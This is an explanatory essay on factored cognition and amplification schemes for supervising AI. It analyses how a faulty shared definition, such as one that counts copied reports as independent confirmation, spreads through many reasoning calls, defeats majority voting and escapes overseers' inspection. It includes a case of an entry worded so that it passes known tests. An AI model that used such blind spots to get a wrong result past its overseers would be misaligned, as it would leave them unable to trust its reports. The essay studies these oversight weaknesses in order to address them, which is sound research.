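# Errors in shared concept libraries used by many reasoners: how they spread, persist and can be withdrawn

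## Why decomposed reasoning needs a shared library of definitions

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people or machines can divide hard thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. It interests AI safety researchers because a person who cannot judge a long, complicated piece of machine reasoning may still be able to judge each short step. Several proposals for training and supervising very capable AI systems rely on this idea and divide a difficult question among many reasoning calls. A reasoning call is a short, bounded piece of work by a person or model that sees only the question it is given and what it looks up.

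Many of those calls will need the same technical terms. A concept library can supply them through a shared store of definitions, criteria and procedures, called entries, that all the calls can consult. If an entry is faulty, every call that relies on it can go wrong in the same way, and comparing those calls with one another may not expose the fault because they all used the same entry. How much this matters depends on how such errors spread, how long they last and whether anyone can undo them.

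### Dividing a question among many calls

*Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes and a computer, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes, but its answer reaches you at once. If every copy can delegate to 100 copies of its own, the two levels of delegation come to 10,101 calls and about 2,500 hours of work. That is more than a working year, though no one involved thinks for more than fifteen minutes.

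A small case from Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* shows the mechanics. Someone has to multiply 351 by 5019 and asks three subquestions:

- What is 351 × 5019? (1,761,669)
  - What is 300 × 5019? (1,505,700)
  - What is 50 × 5019? (250,950)
  - What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019? (1,761,669)

A different person handles each line and may split it further. The person who multiplies 50 by 5019 does not know, or need to know, that someone wants the product of 351 and 5019.

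In practice such a tree has a limit on the number of calls. Without that limit, the tree is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an idealised arrangement that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016. In HCH a person answers a question by putting subquestions to copies of the same arrangement, which can put subquestions to further copies, and so on without end. Nobody could run HCH, but it is useful as a target. Researchers can ask whether its answers would be good, and separately whether a system that could be built would come close to them.

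### Amplification and distillation

The method for coming close has two alternating steps. Amplification means building a more capable reasoner by combining many calls to a weaker one. Distillation means training a faster model to imitate the combined system, so that the next round can start from there. Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, puts the whole loop in one line of pseudocode, where H is the human and A the current model:

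A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how the loop starts. At first the model answers at random and can't help, so the human answers only what a person can answer alone. The model learns to copy those simple answers. The human can then break a slightly harder question into simple ones, give them to the model and combine its answers, and the model learns to copy that too. The amplified system stays a little ahead of the model, which is repeatedly trained to match it. Without distillation, the computation would grow exponentially. Ought (2018), in a talk about the project, puts the size of a tree that doubles at each step on the order of 2ⁿ after n steps, whereas with faithful distillation each round needs only a handful of calls to the latest model.

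The hope is that both steps preserve alignment, meaning roughly that the system keeps trying to do what its overseer wants. Cotra hopes amplification does this because each copy still makes each decision as a human assistant would. A shared library makes that reason somewhat less secure, because each decision now depends partly on a text outside the assistant.

Christiano and colleagues use the tree only to train the model by distillation, and then discard it. If the calls in some round consulted a library, the model learns to reproduce the answers that the library led to, and correcting a library entry later does not change what the model has already learned.

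Their experiments did not test the effect of faulty entries. The team trained a model on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph of 64 points, and it learned almost as fast as a model with direct access to the right answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the "expert" per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of examples. But the expert was a hand-written program, and the team acknowledged that the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real problems. More importantly here, certain basic questions in each task automatically receive the correct answer. In one task, the model works out the value of a variable from a long series of assignments, and the first of these questions is how the variable is defined. The experiments therefore assumed a library without errors.

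### What a short call cannot work out alone

The multiplication tree needs no library because everyone who takes part already means the same thing by multiplication. Most questions involve terms that people may understand differently. For example, Christiano and colleagues sketch a tree for comparing two designs for a city's transit system. One branch estimates construction costs and another estimates maintenance costs, each by finding comparable projects. Suppose the first call treats a tram line as comparable to the proposed metro and the second does not. The two cost figures then come from different sets of projects, and their total describes neither set. Each call may have done a sensible job, but they had no agreed definition of "comparable".

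Some concepts take longer to form than a single call allows. Ought gives the example of a question about what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. Somebody who has never met that part of physics probably cannot learn enough in fifteen minutes to answer it, and 100 equally ignorant assistants do not obviously help. Ought's more general example is a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. An ordinary reader reaches it after solving dozens of easier problems, and has built up concepts and rules of thumb on the way. People with fifteen minutes each have no such history, so something written down has to take its place. Ought's speaker was not sure how to do this, but suggested starting with explicit representations of what the textbook's statements mean, which other calls could query. The speaker later conceded that worked examples tend to make decomposition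 look better than it is, because the long-run job is to specify general procedures for learning and reasoning with concepts, which looks harder to get right.

Without a separate library, a parent call could write the definition into every subquestion it asks. That works for a short definition and a shallow tree, but the wording still comes from one place, so it is still a shared library, sent along with the questions. Alternatively, each call could ask a fresh call what the term means. The answers would then vary from branch to branch unless the system stored the first one for reuse, which would make it a library entry. Ought also lets calls consult Google and Wikipedia, and Wikipedia is itself a shared library.

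A better objection is that the calls can go to a language model that already knows the subject. A present-day model was trained on physics textbooks, so supersymmetry would not stop it as it stops a novice with fifteen minutes. This narrows the need for shared definitions, but it mostly leaves the need for shared *criteria*, where several readings are reasonable and the calls have to settle on one, such as what counts as a comparable project, a serious side effect or a confirmed claim. A later tutorial page, Ought's *Factored Cognition*, applies decomposition to language models and uses the word "recipe" for a program that sets out how to break a task down. A recipe that thousands of model calls follow is a shared procedure, so it is a library entry by the definition above.

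Reasoners limited to short calls are also poorly placed to check what they inherit. In late 2018 Ought had 103 volunteer programmers work in relay on mathematical programming problems, with ten minutes each before they passed their code and notes to the next person. They started 40 problems and solved four. One participant recalled that reading the problem and the accumulated notes sometimes took the entire ten minutes. In the longest chain, of 41 turns, one faulty line of code survived to the end. This was a loose exploratory test with inexperienced participants spread thinly over the problems, so it is weak evidence about decomposition in general. But it illustrates how a small inherited mistake can persist through many turns when no one has time to look for it.

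### Three pictures of the human in HCH

William Saunders, an alignment researcher, described three ways to imagine what the "human" in HCH does. They differ a good deal in where that human's concepts come from.

Saunders called the first picture Mechanical Turk, after Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker named Bob receives a question in ordinary language, thinks briefly, asks other workers subquestions and writes an answer. He relies on his own understanding of words like "safe" and "confirmed". The case for trusting the system is that Bob is well-intentioned and reasons as people do, and that someone can read the messages the workers send.

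In the Lookup Table, a safety team led by a researcher named Alice writes down 100 million possible queries that are supposed to capture all of human reasoning. For each query, the team also writes the subquestions to ask and a little code for combining the answers. A call consists of finding the right row, with no Bob involved.

In the Overseer's Manual, Bob now works from a handbook. Alice's team has written instructions for breaking questions down, has run many experiments on how people like Bob use them, and monitors his work. Saunders compares this to translation. Nobody could print every ten-word English sentence beside its German equivalent, but one can train a person to translate any of them. Similarly, Bob with his manual is in effect a compressed version of the table.

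The table and the manual are effectively concept libraries. One team writes a text in advance, many calls consult it, and no single call has the time or context to rework it. The table's row for "is this claim confirmed?" is an entry, and so is the manual's paragraph on the same subject. A mistake in either will recur wherever the question recurs. Saunders pointed out that a person can notice a typo in a question and still answer it properly, while a table fails unless its makers anticipated the typo. This ability probably helps less when the manual itself is wrong, since Bob's job is to follow it.

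Saunders considered the Mechanical Turk picture incomplete because it leaves out the preparatory work of Alice's team, though whether a manual would make HCH safe is disputed. Errors can be shared in that picture too, because in its ideal version every worker is a copy of one person, and any misconception that person holds is present in every call. If the misconception is in a written entry, someone can at least find it and correct it there.

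### A definition that counts copies

Suppose a health agency wants to know whether a drug is safe, and gives the question to a large tree of calls. A fragment of the tree might look like this:

- Is the drug safe enough to prescribe?
  - Does it damage the liver?
    - Which sources state that it does not?
    - Have independent sources confirmed that statement?
  - Does it interact badly with common heart medicines?
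    - Which sources state that it does not?
    - Have independent sources confirmed that statement?

The question about confirmation comes up for every organ, dose and group of patients. A thousand calls have to answer it, and all of them look up the same entry:

> A claim is independently confirmed when two sources with no author in common state it.

The entry is wrong because two sources with different authors may both have copied a third, but it sounds reasonable, and a call can apply it in a minute by comparing two lists of names. Suppose the manufacturer's report states that the drug does not harm the liver, and a review article and a textbook chapter both repeat that statement from the report. A call that finds the article and the chapter sees no shared author and returns "confirmed". The agency then counts one report as two independent findings.

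Nobody who inspects that call will find a mistake in it, because it applied the definition correctly. Ought worried about failures of this general type, in which no individual step looks wrong to the worker doing it and nobody sees the whole. An ordinary mistake starts in one call and has to pass from call to call, either up the tree in a wrong answer or down it in a badly worded subquestion. The faulty entry comes in at a thousand points in the tree at once, and a call near the top may well treat the many "confirmed" answers as reassurance.

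Medicine has a real case similar to this one. *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis* (Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues, 1997) collected 84 published trials of ondansetron, a drug against vomiting after surgery, in which 11,980 patients received the drug. Data from nine of the trials had appeared in 23 publications, including four pairs of almost identical reports by completely different authors. The agency's entry would count the two reports in each pair as independent confirmation. According to *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology*, the duplicates made the drug look 23 per cent more beneficial than it was. A review of harms could double-count in the same way.

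The oncology paper also suggests what a better entry would look like. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, requires its reviewers to group all reports of a study and count the study once. To follow a rule like that, a call has to look for signs of shared data, such as matching trial registration numbers, overlapping recruitment periods or similar sample sizes. This takes longer than comparing author lists, and some sources don't give these details, so someone writing an entry for very short calls might understandably settle for comparing authors.

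### Four faults an entry can have

The agency's entry is wrong as it stands, but small changes to the story give it three other faults.

| Fault | Meaning | In the drug review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | A reader who takes the entry exactly as its writer meant it still gets a bad answer | Two copies of one report count as independent confirmation |
| Ambiguous | Careful readers can take the entry in more than one way | One call takes "source" to mean an article, another takes it to mean the trial behind the article |
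| Outdated | The entry used to give good answers, and circumstances have changed | The rule worked while calls searched a list that librarians had cleared of repeat reports, but the calls now search everything |
| Manipulated | Someone worded the entry so as to get a particular result | The manufacturer has "no data in common" changed to "no author in common", then publishes one trial under two sets of names |

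An entry can have several of these faults at once, and readers cannot always tell which from its wording. The outdated and manipulated entries in the table could be worded identically, but they differ in their history and so in how someone might catch them. The outdated entry would have passed a test on the day it was written. Whoever manipulated the other entry may know which tests the agency runs and can choose wording that passes them. Calls that use the wrong entry agree with one another, so their agreement does not alert an overseer to the error. Calls that use the ambiguous entry may disagree, which an overseer might notice or might mistake for a real conflict in the evidence.

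## Writable workspaces and purely functional decomposition

How far a faulty statement spreads depends on which calls can read it and which can change it. Ought described the options in March 2018, in the taxonomy that contains the multiplication example, and then built two prototypes, Mosaic and Patchwork. The taxonomy starts with one person answering one question and adds one mechanism at a time.

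The designs range from purely functional decomposition to writable workspaces. In a functional decomposition, calls affect each other only through the questions they pass down and the answers they return. A writable workspace is a store that calls can change while other calls are reading it. Ought leaned towards functional designs, though its taxonomy covers several that allow some editing.

### Recursive calls and pointers

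In the basic recursive design, a call sees a small workspace: its question, the subquestions it has asked so far and their answers, and a space for its reply. Suppose a call in the drug review checks one statement about the liver and wrongly replies "confirmed". Only its parent, the call that asked, reads that reply. The parent can't change it, but can ask again or treat it with caution. If the parent accepts it, the mistake becomes part of the parent's own answer, which is all the next call up sees. Calls in other branches never see the mistake, so they can't copy it or object to it.

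Ought admitted that this demands a lot of each person. A mistake at the top ruins the answer, however good the work below it. Someone lower down can pass most of the work to others, but still has to split the question sensibly and tell the parent how far to rely on the answer.

Pointers let a question include a book or a list of a million numbers, which would be too long to type out in full. In Ought's scheme, the writer puts square brackets around part of a message, and the recipient sees a numbered reference such as #1 instead. The recipient can open the reference or pass it on unopened. A parent in the drug review could send the definition of "confirmed" to its checks this way, and each check could pass it to a further call that compares the author lists. Every call that holds the reference can read the definition but not alter it. However, a wrong definition can pass through several calls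 that never open it and still affect the top answer through the replies of the calls that do. Pointers also make it easy to give every branch the same text, which is most of what a concept library needs.

### Edits and stale marks

Workspaces in these designs are append-only, so new lines go under the old ones. Several people may work on one workspace in turn. A person can't pause mid-thought until a subquestion is answered, so Ought would have one worker handle the workspace up to the first subquestion and another take over when the answer arrives. If the first worker writes something wrong, later workers can read it and add a correction, but the wrong line stays. If the last worker misses the correction, the error gets into the reply and reaches the parent.

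Ought then considers letting workers overwrite and delete. A workspace might have two slots, A and B, and the result of a new subquestion would replace whatever was in A. A later worker could then remove the incorrect line altogether. They could also remove a correct line by accident, and the next worker, who sees only the current version, would not know it had been there. Either change would still affect the rest of the tree through the workspace's reply.

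The workspaces described so far close when the reply is sent, but persistent workspaces stay open. Each might start with the reply "I don't know", and the system keeps showing it to people, who can improve it a little or pass. When somebody changes a reply, the system sends the new version to the parent workspace and marks the parent "stale", so another person has to look at it. When somebody rewords a subquestion, the system marks the child workspace stale. A correction in the liver branch therefore moves up one level at a time, as does a bad edit. The top answer is still based on the old reply until people have worked through every stale workspace on the way up. Ought needed a rule for choosing which workspace to show next, and thought that looping over all of them might be enough in theory.

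Stale marks don't reach the answers that used a corrected library entry, because they travel along links between parent and child, and a call that looks something up creates no such link. Ought suggests tracking which computations used a piece of outside information, so that the system can mark them when the information changes. Truth maintenance systems, programs that record what each conclusion depends on, do this for beliefs in general. Without such a record, correcting the definition of "confirmed" leaves in place every answer that the old definition produced.

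### Inspecting the whole tree

To find failures that can't be seen from any single workspace, Ought proposed reflection, a command that gives a call a pointer to the entire tree of questions and answers. The call can then start other calls to examine the tree, for instance to find out how the budget was used or whether any step searched more than a million possibilities. With reflection, calls outside the liver branch can read a wrong statement inside it. They can't change the statement, but they can report it to the call that ordered the inspection, and the report then reaches the top in the usual way.

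Inspecting the tree is probably the most promising of the mechanisms for catching a faulty entry, since an inspector who looks across it might notice that every check compares authors rather than trials. But the inspectors are also short calls. Ought suspected that this was circular, because a system that can't yet solve hard problems in small pieces may not be able to understand its own computations in small pieces. And an inspector who looks up "confirmed" to judge the checks will get the same faulty entry.

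Ought's prototype, *Patchwork*, let calls pass trees of workspaces around and inspect them, but an inspector could not tell which pointers a call had opened. So anyone who found a bad entry would have had no reliable way to list the calls that had read it.

### What a call should do

Ought preferred functional structures because they allow a simple instruction: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." If a call's only output is its reply, a well-meaning worker can follow that instruction and an overseer can judge the worker by it. A mutation (a change to existing data) can affect distant calls in the tree without passing through the parent, which Ought thought made the intended behaviour less clear.

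Suppose a worker on the liver question finds that the shared definition of "confirmed" excludes conference abstracts, where most of the reports of liver damage are. The worker changes the definition to admit them, and the parent gets a better answer. But in the heart-medicine branch, half the checks have already used the stricter definition, and the rest now use the looser one. Nobody there asked for the change or hears about it. To take that branch into account, the worker would have to know what the other branches are doing, and the tree is designed so that workers don't need to know that. An overseer who later reads every message in the heart-medicine branch will not find the cause of the inconsistency. This problem seems at least as serious as the confusion over instructions.

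When someone realises that a question was badly worded, a Patchwork worker can ask a new one and attach the old computation, so that later calls reuse whatever is still good. Ought said that if immutable data could not imitate edits well enough, the team should reconsider allowing real edits.

### What a functional tree loses

A worker in a functional tree answers its question and then stops. Suppose a worker is asked whether two papers mention an interaction with a heart medicine. It finds that they do, and also notices that both papers contain identical tables of patients. This matters a great deal to the liver branch, which is treating the papers as independent. But the worker can tell only its parent, which asked about something else and may have allowed only a very short reply. In a shared workspace, the worker could leave a note beside the papers for anyone who relies on them.

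Before the taxonomy, *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace* (Stuhlmüller, 2017) proposed an arrangement of this kind for Ought. Software and people edit a shared outline of notes, and a person who sees a problem can change the outline at any time.

A later design uses specialist agents to notice errors. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), language-model agents communicate only through one public store that all of them can read and write. A critic agent points out errors in the stored messages, and another agent looks for contradictions. The second agent might well catch an ambiguous entry, but it would have little basis for flagging the entry that counts copies.

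Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has tried both arrangements with large groups of AI agents. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first attempt in which agents of equal status coordinated through one shared file. They failed to release the locks that kept others from writing, or wrote without taking a lock, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a related problem at Anthropic, where sixteen agents working on shared code all hit the same bug, and each fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. But sharing also let Carlini assign one agent to merge duplicate code and another to criticise the design of the whole project, which an agent that sees only one branch cannot do.

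Cursor's next system was much closer to a functional tree. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) describes planners that split the work recursively and workers that each have their own copy of the code, talk to no other worker and send one report to the planner that requested it. The report includes the result, any concerns and unexpected findings. A worker that notices a duplicated table could therefore mention it there, but other planners would learn of it only if each planner along the way chose to pass it on.

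Isolation also caused problems. According to Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, planners that did not know about each other built the same concept in different ways. When Cursor had its agents rebuild the SQLite database from its manual, one run of the older system produced 54 software packages, including three separate versions of the part that handles SQL. Cursor responded by bringing back shared text. Planners now record decisions in common design documents, and agents maintain a "Field Guide" whose index every agent receives at the start. With the same model, the new system produced nine packages and logged fewer than a thousand conflicting edits in four hours, while the older system logged more than 70,000 in under two hours. Cursor changed many things at once, so it is hard to know how much the documents contributed. The Field Guide is also a writable concept library,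 so a wrong line in its index would reach every agent that started afterwards.

When one of Cursor's agents changes core code, whatever relied on the old version fails to compile, and the agents that run into the errors find a comment giving the reason for the change. This works much like a stale mark with an explanation attached. A library of ordinary definitions lacks this signal, so changing what "confirmed" means in a drug review produces no error in the work that relied on the old meaning.

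### Why an immutable library can still mislead everyone

One compromise is to let every call read the library but none change it. This meets Ought's objection to mutation, because no call can affect a distant one by editing the library. Ought was willing to treat Google and Wikipedia as functional in this sense, as long as their information changes slowly compared with the time it takes to solve the problem.

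Immutability does not correct a mistake that was in the library from the start. Every call that opens the faulty entry reads the same words, so the mistake can cause a common-mode failure, in which several supposedly separate components fail on the same input from a shared cause. Immutability does prevent silent changes, so an overseer can establish afterwards what each call read, but a worker who spots the fault halfway through cannot fix it for anyone else. Pinned versions, which a call keeps using after newer ones appear, involve the same trade-off.

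*From Spark to Fire* (2026) provides some evidence that the pattern of connections affects how fast an error spreads. It tracked how much of a group of language-model agents an error had reached. Errors saturated the group quickly when the agents were highly connected or communicated through a hub, and accumulated more slowly when communication was decentralised. A library that every call consults is much like a hub, but these agents were exchanging messages, so the comparison is loose.

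### How caching makes an entry out of a mistake

A tree that starts without a library can acquire one through caching. The system saves each response and reuses it whenever the same workspace comes up again. Suppose a tired worker on the first check in the drug review has to say what counts as independent confirmation, and mistakenly replies "two sources with no author in common". The system stores the reply and reuses it for the next 999 checks without consulting a human, so the mistake becomes a library entry that nobody decided to write.

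Patchwork's caching assumes that a person is a pure function from contexts to actions, so that the same screen always produces the same response. But people vary, and another worker, or the same worker at another time, might have mentioned shared data. Without the cache, some of the thousand replies would have differed, and the disagreement might have attracted attention.

Pointers let a cached reply apply to more cases, because if a worker acts without opening a pointer, the system can reuse that action for anything the pointer could refer to. Suppose a worker is asked "Do #1 and #2 independently confirm #3?" and, without opening any of the three, responds by asking whether #1 and #2 have an author in common. The system will then reuse that response when the same question is asked about any claim about any drug.

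Ought (2018) describes how Derek Elkins, an engineer there, taught a later prototype to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a very small notation that can express any computation. Elkins answered the system's questions for two short expressions, and the stored actions were enough to evaluate all later ones automatically, including infinite loops. A wrong stored action would have affected every later expression that needed it. Elkins could check for such errors because the prototype displayed its stored actions as program code. A stored judgement about medical evidence would be harder to check by reading, since the faulty definition of "confirmed" looks correct.

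How far a stored mistake spreads also depends on how closely two workspaces must match for a response to be reused. Patchwork reused a response only when the context was identical. Ought expected that showing each worker a remaining budget would prevent reuse by making many contexts differ. It considered replacing the cache with a predictor that treats similar contexts alike. The predictor would save more work but also apply each mistake more widely.

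### The same misunderstanding in three places

A small version of the drug review shows how much the location of a fault can matter. One top call starts four organ calls, and each of those starts five checks, one per claim, for 25 calls in all. For every organ, three of the five claims have independent support and two rest on copies of a single report. An organ passes if at least four of its claims are confirmed, and the top call reports the drug as safe only if all four organs pass. With a correct definition, each organ has only three confirmed claims, so none passes and the top answer is "not established".

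Now suppose someone mistakes copies for independent sources. It might be the worker doing one check of a copied claim, the worker on the liver call (who writes the bad definition into all five subquestions), or whoever wrote the library entry.

| | One check | Liver call | Library entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that use the bad definition | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Checks that give a wrong answer | 1 | 2 | 8 |
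| Claims reported as confirmed (correct figure: 12) | 13 | 14 | 20 |
| Organs that pass (correct figure: 0) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Top answer | Not established | Not established | Safe |

If the system caches the first worker's definition and supplies it to the other checks, the "Library entry" column applies instead of the "One check" column.

The top answer survives the two local faults only because of how this tree combines its results. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that the calls in such a tree work on different subtasks, so extra branches add no redundancy. In the multiplication tree, for example, one wrong product makes the final result wrong. Likewise, if the other three organs had good evidence and only the liver fell short, a single error in one of the liver's copied claims would be enough to make the top call declare the drug safe.

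A slip and a faulty entry can lead to the same wrong answer, but repeating the check is more likely to expose the slip. A fresh worker may well not make the same slip, in which case an overseer will see two answers that disagree. If the entry is faulty, the fresh worker looks up the same definition and replies "confirmed" again.

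## The arithmetic of a shared mistake

An overseer who does not trust a single check can run the same check in several calls and accept the majority answer. Engineers have redundant flight computers vote for this reason, and Christiano's "reliability amplification" would do the same with copies of an AI system. How much voting helps depends heavily on whether the voters' errors are independent, meaning that one voter's error makes another's neither more nor less likely.

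### Three voters

Suppose three calls answer a yes-or-no question, each errs with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two calls err, which can happen in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p). It is also wrong if all three err, with probability p³. The total is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each call errs 10% of the time, the vote errs 2.8% of the time. As long as each call errs less than half the time, adding voters brings the vote's error rate down towards zero. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, now known as his jury theorem, in 1785.

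Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, derive the same formula in a way that shows where it depends on independence. They start from the chance that each pair of programs fails together, which they can write as p² only by assuming independence. Under that assumption, if three programs each fail once in a million runs and run once a second, the chance of a wrong vote within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without it, they could say only that the chance is between zero and about one in a hundred. In the worst case, errors always occur in pairs, and a vote of three fails one and a half times as often as a single program.

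Keeping voters apart does not make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who vote in secret and never meet can still go wrong together because they share evidence, a language or a set of concepts. Reasoning calls that use the same library can also go wrong together, even if they exchange no messages.

### One entry behind every vote

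Suppose the drug review's entry for "independently confirmed" has a 1% chance of being faulty, and take a claim that rests on two copies of one report, where the fault matters. A call with a sound entry still slips 1% of the time. A call with the faulty entry gives the wrong answer 90% of the time, and otherwise happens to notice the copying and answers correctly. The error rate of a single call is then

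0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.0189, or 1.89%

With p = 0.0189, the formula for three independent voters predicts that the vote fails about 0.11% of the time. But all three calls read the same entry, so the calculation has to treat the sound and faulty entries separately. With a sound entry, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time. With a faulty one, it fails 97.2% of the time. The true figure is

0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 0.972 ≈ 0.0100, or 1.0%

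This is more than nine times the prediction. The vote removed nearly all the slips, cutting their contribution to the error rate from 0.99 percentage points, out of the original 1.89, to 0.03. But the faulty entry's contribution rose slightly, from 0.90 points to 0.97. That entry causes a little under half of the errors in single calls and 97% of the failed votes.

| Voters | Failure rate if errors were independent | Actual failure rate |
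|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89% | 1.89% |
| 3 | 0.11% | 1.002% |
| 5 | 0.007% | 0.992% |
| 7 | 0.0004% | 0.997% |
| Very many | 0% | 1% |

With five voters the rate dips just below 1%, because a majority of the calls can still be right by luck when the entry is faulty. That becomes less likely as the group grows, and the rate settles at 1%, the chance that the entry is faulty, however many voters are added.

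*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves that as a jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the shared evidence is not misleading. In one example, the wind carries an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and every juror sees the hair. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to read the evidence as an ideal observer would, but an ideal observer would also convict. In the simplest version of the model, where jurors read all evidence equally well, even a unanimous vote of ten million may not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

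An overseer of the drug review might do a little better than that by looking at the size of the minority. If 100 calls check the same claim, about one gives a minority answer when the entry is sound, and about ten do when it is faulty. Ten minority answers would be a reason to look at the entry, however clear the majority. This works only because some calls reach the right answer despite the fault. If the faulty entry misled 99 calls in 100, the vote would split about 99 to 1 whether the entry was sound or faulty.

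Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters err independently and that each is right more often than not. Among calls that read the same entry, the remaining errors may well be independent, but calls that read the faulty entry are right only 10% of the time. Averaged over both states of the library, the calls are right 98% of the time, but they are no longer independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension between the two assumptions, which realistic cases almost never satisfy together.

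### Questions that vary in difficulty

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of a program from one specification and letting the versions vote. The NASA researchers Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the mathematics of this approach in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, assuming that the teams really did work independently. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input x. θ is near zero for an easy input and near one for an input that most programmers would handle wrongly.

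For any particular input, two randomly chosen programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ². Averaging over the inputs that arrive in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the failure rate of a single program, and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is never negative, and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Seeing one program fail suggests that the input was hard, which makes it more likely that the other failed too.

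Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The gap can be much larger. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a made-up example with five possible inputs, one of which arrives 99% of the time and never causes a failure. Each of the others causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A single program fails 0.58% of the time, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time. In the example they fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

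In the drug review, a sound entry gives θ = 0.01 and a faulty one gives θ = 0.90. The chance that two calls both err is 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.90², or 0.82%, compared with 0.036% if their errors were independent. If one call has erred, the chance that a second has too is 43%. A library entry is therefore a very strong source of variation in θ, because it changes the difficulty of a whole class of questions at once.

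In this model, if no input makes more than half of the programs fail, a majority vote does at least as well on average as a single program. If some inputs do, the failure rate of a very large vote approaches the probability of encountering one of those inputs. (Inputs on which exactly half of the programs fail count at half weight.) Eckhardt and Lee give one example in which a vote among seven programs does better than a vote among any other number, and another in which 60% of programs fail on a small set of inputs and voting does worse than using one program.

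Even mild variation in difficulty raises the number of versions needed. In another example, almost 99% of inputs cause no failures, and the hardest cause only one program in ten to fail. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas the independence formula gives five. Eckhardt and Lee invented these distributions because they had no data on real ones. Soon afterwards, John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment with 27 programs, which researchers repeated in 2026, showed that versions do fail together more often than independence predicts.

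Testing may not reveal the problem in time. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and suppose that joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and someone who then assumed independence would put the failure rate more than 300 times too low. A shared library also makes it easy to overestimate how much testing has taken place. A thousand calls that consult one entry provide a thousand tests of how calls apply it, but only one sample of the process that produced it. Even a check of 50 separately written entries, each with a 1% chance of a fault, would find no faults about 60% of the time.

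### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws on the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens when teams have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing routines. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and for one program from method A and one from method B

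P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than independence predicts.

The drug review could use two definitions of independent confirmation. Calls using definition A check for a shared author, and calls using definition B check for a shared trial registration number. Suppose 10% of claims rest on copies that have different authors but the same registration number. On these, A calls are wrong half the time and B calls 2% of the time. Another 10% rest on copies that share an author but give no number, and the error rates are reversed. On all other claims, both kinds of call are wrong 2% of the time. Each kind is then wrong on 6.8% of claims overall. Two A calls are both wrong on 2.5% of claims,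 but an A call and a B call are both wrong on only 0.23%, half the 0.46% expected if their errors were independent. If the review accepts a claim only when an A call and a B call both confirm it, it will accept very few claims that rest on copies.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports negative dependence in an experiment with programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Some pairs of faults caused failures together far less often than chance would suggest. In those pairs, one program's fault always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0, so the two faults could never make both programs wrong at once. Similarly, a definition that errs only by being too strict and one that errs only by being too lenient can't both mislead on the same claim.

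Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application, because estimating the covariance takes many programs written by each method. They also warn that if the second method is much less reliable than the first, a pair with one program from each can do worse than two programs from the first. When three programs decide by majority vote, using different methods may not help at all, and Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the methods that didn't depend on conditions nobody can check in practice.

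When reasoners use a library, the entries they look up also have to differ. Ten calls can use different models, prompts and search strategies and still all rely on the same wrong definition of "confirmed".

### How many voters a committee is worth

A common way to summarise dependence is to ask how many independent voters would give as much information as the actual ones. Let ρ be the correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters always err together. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the variance of the number of correct votes as np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The last factor measures how much more the total varies than it would with independent voters. Dividing n by that factor gives the effective number of voters:

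n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the equivalent number of independent calls approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. In the drug review, ρ is about 0.42, so three calls are worth 1.6 independent ones and a thousand are worth 2.4.

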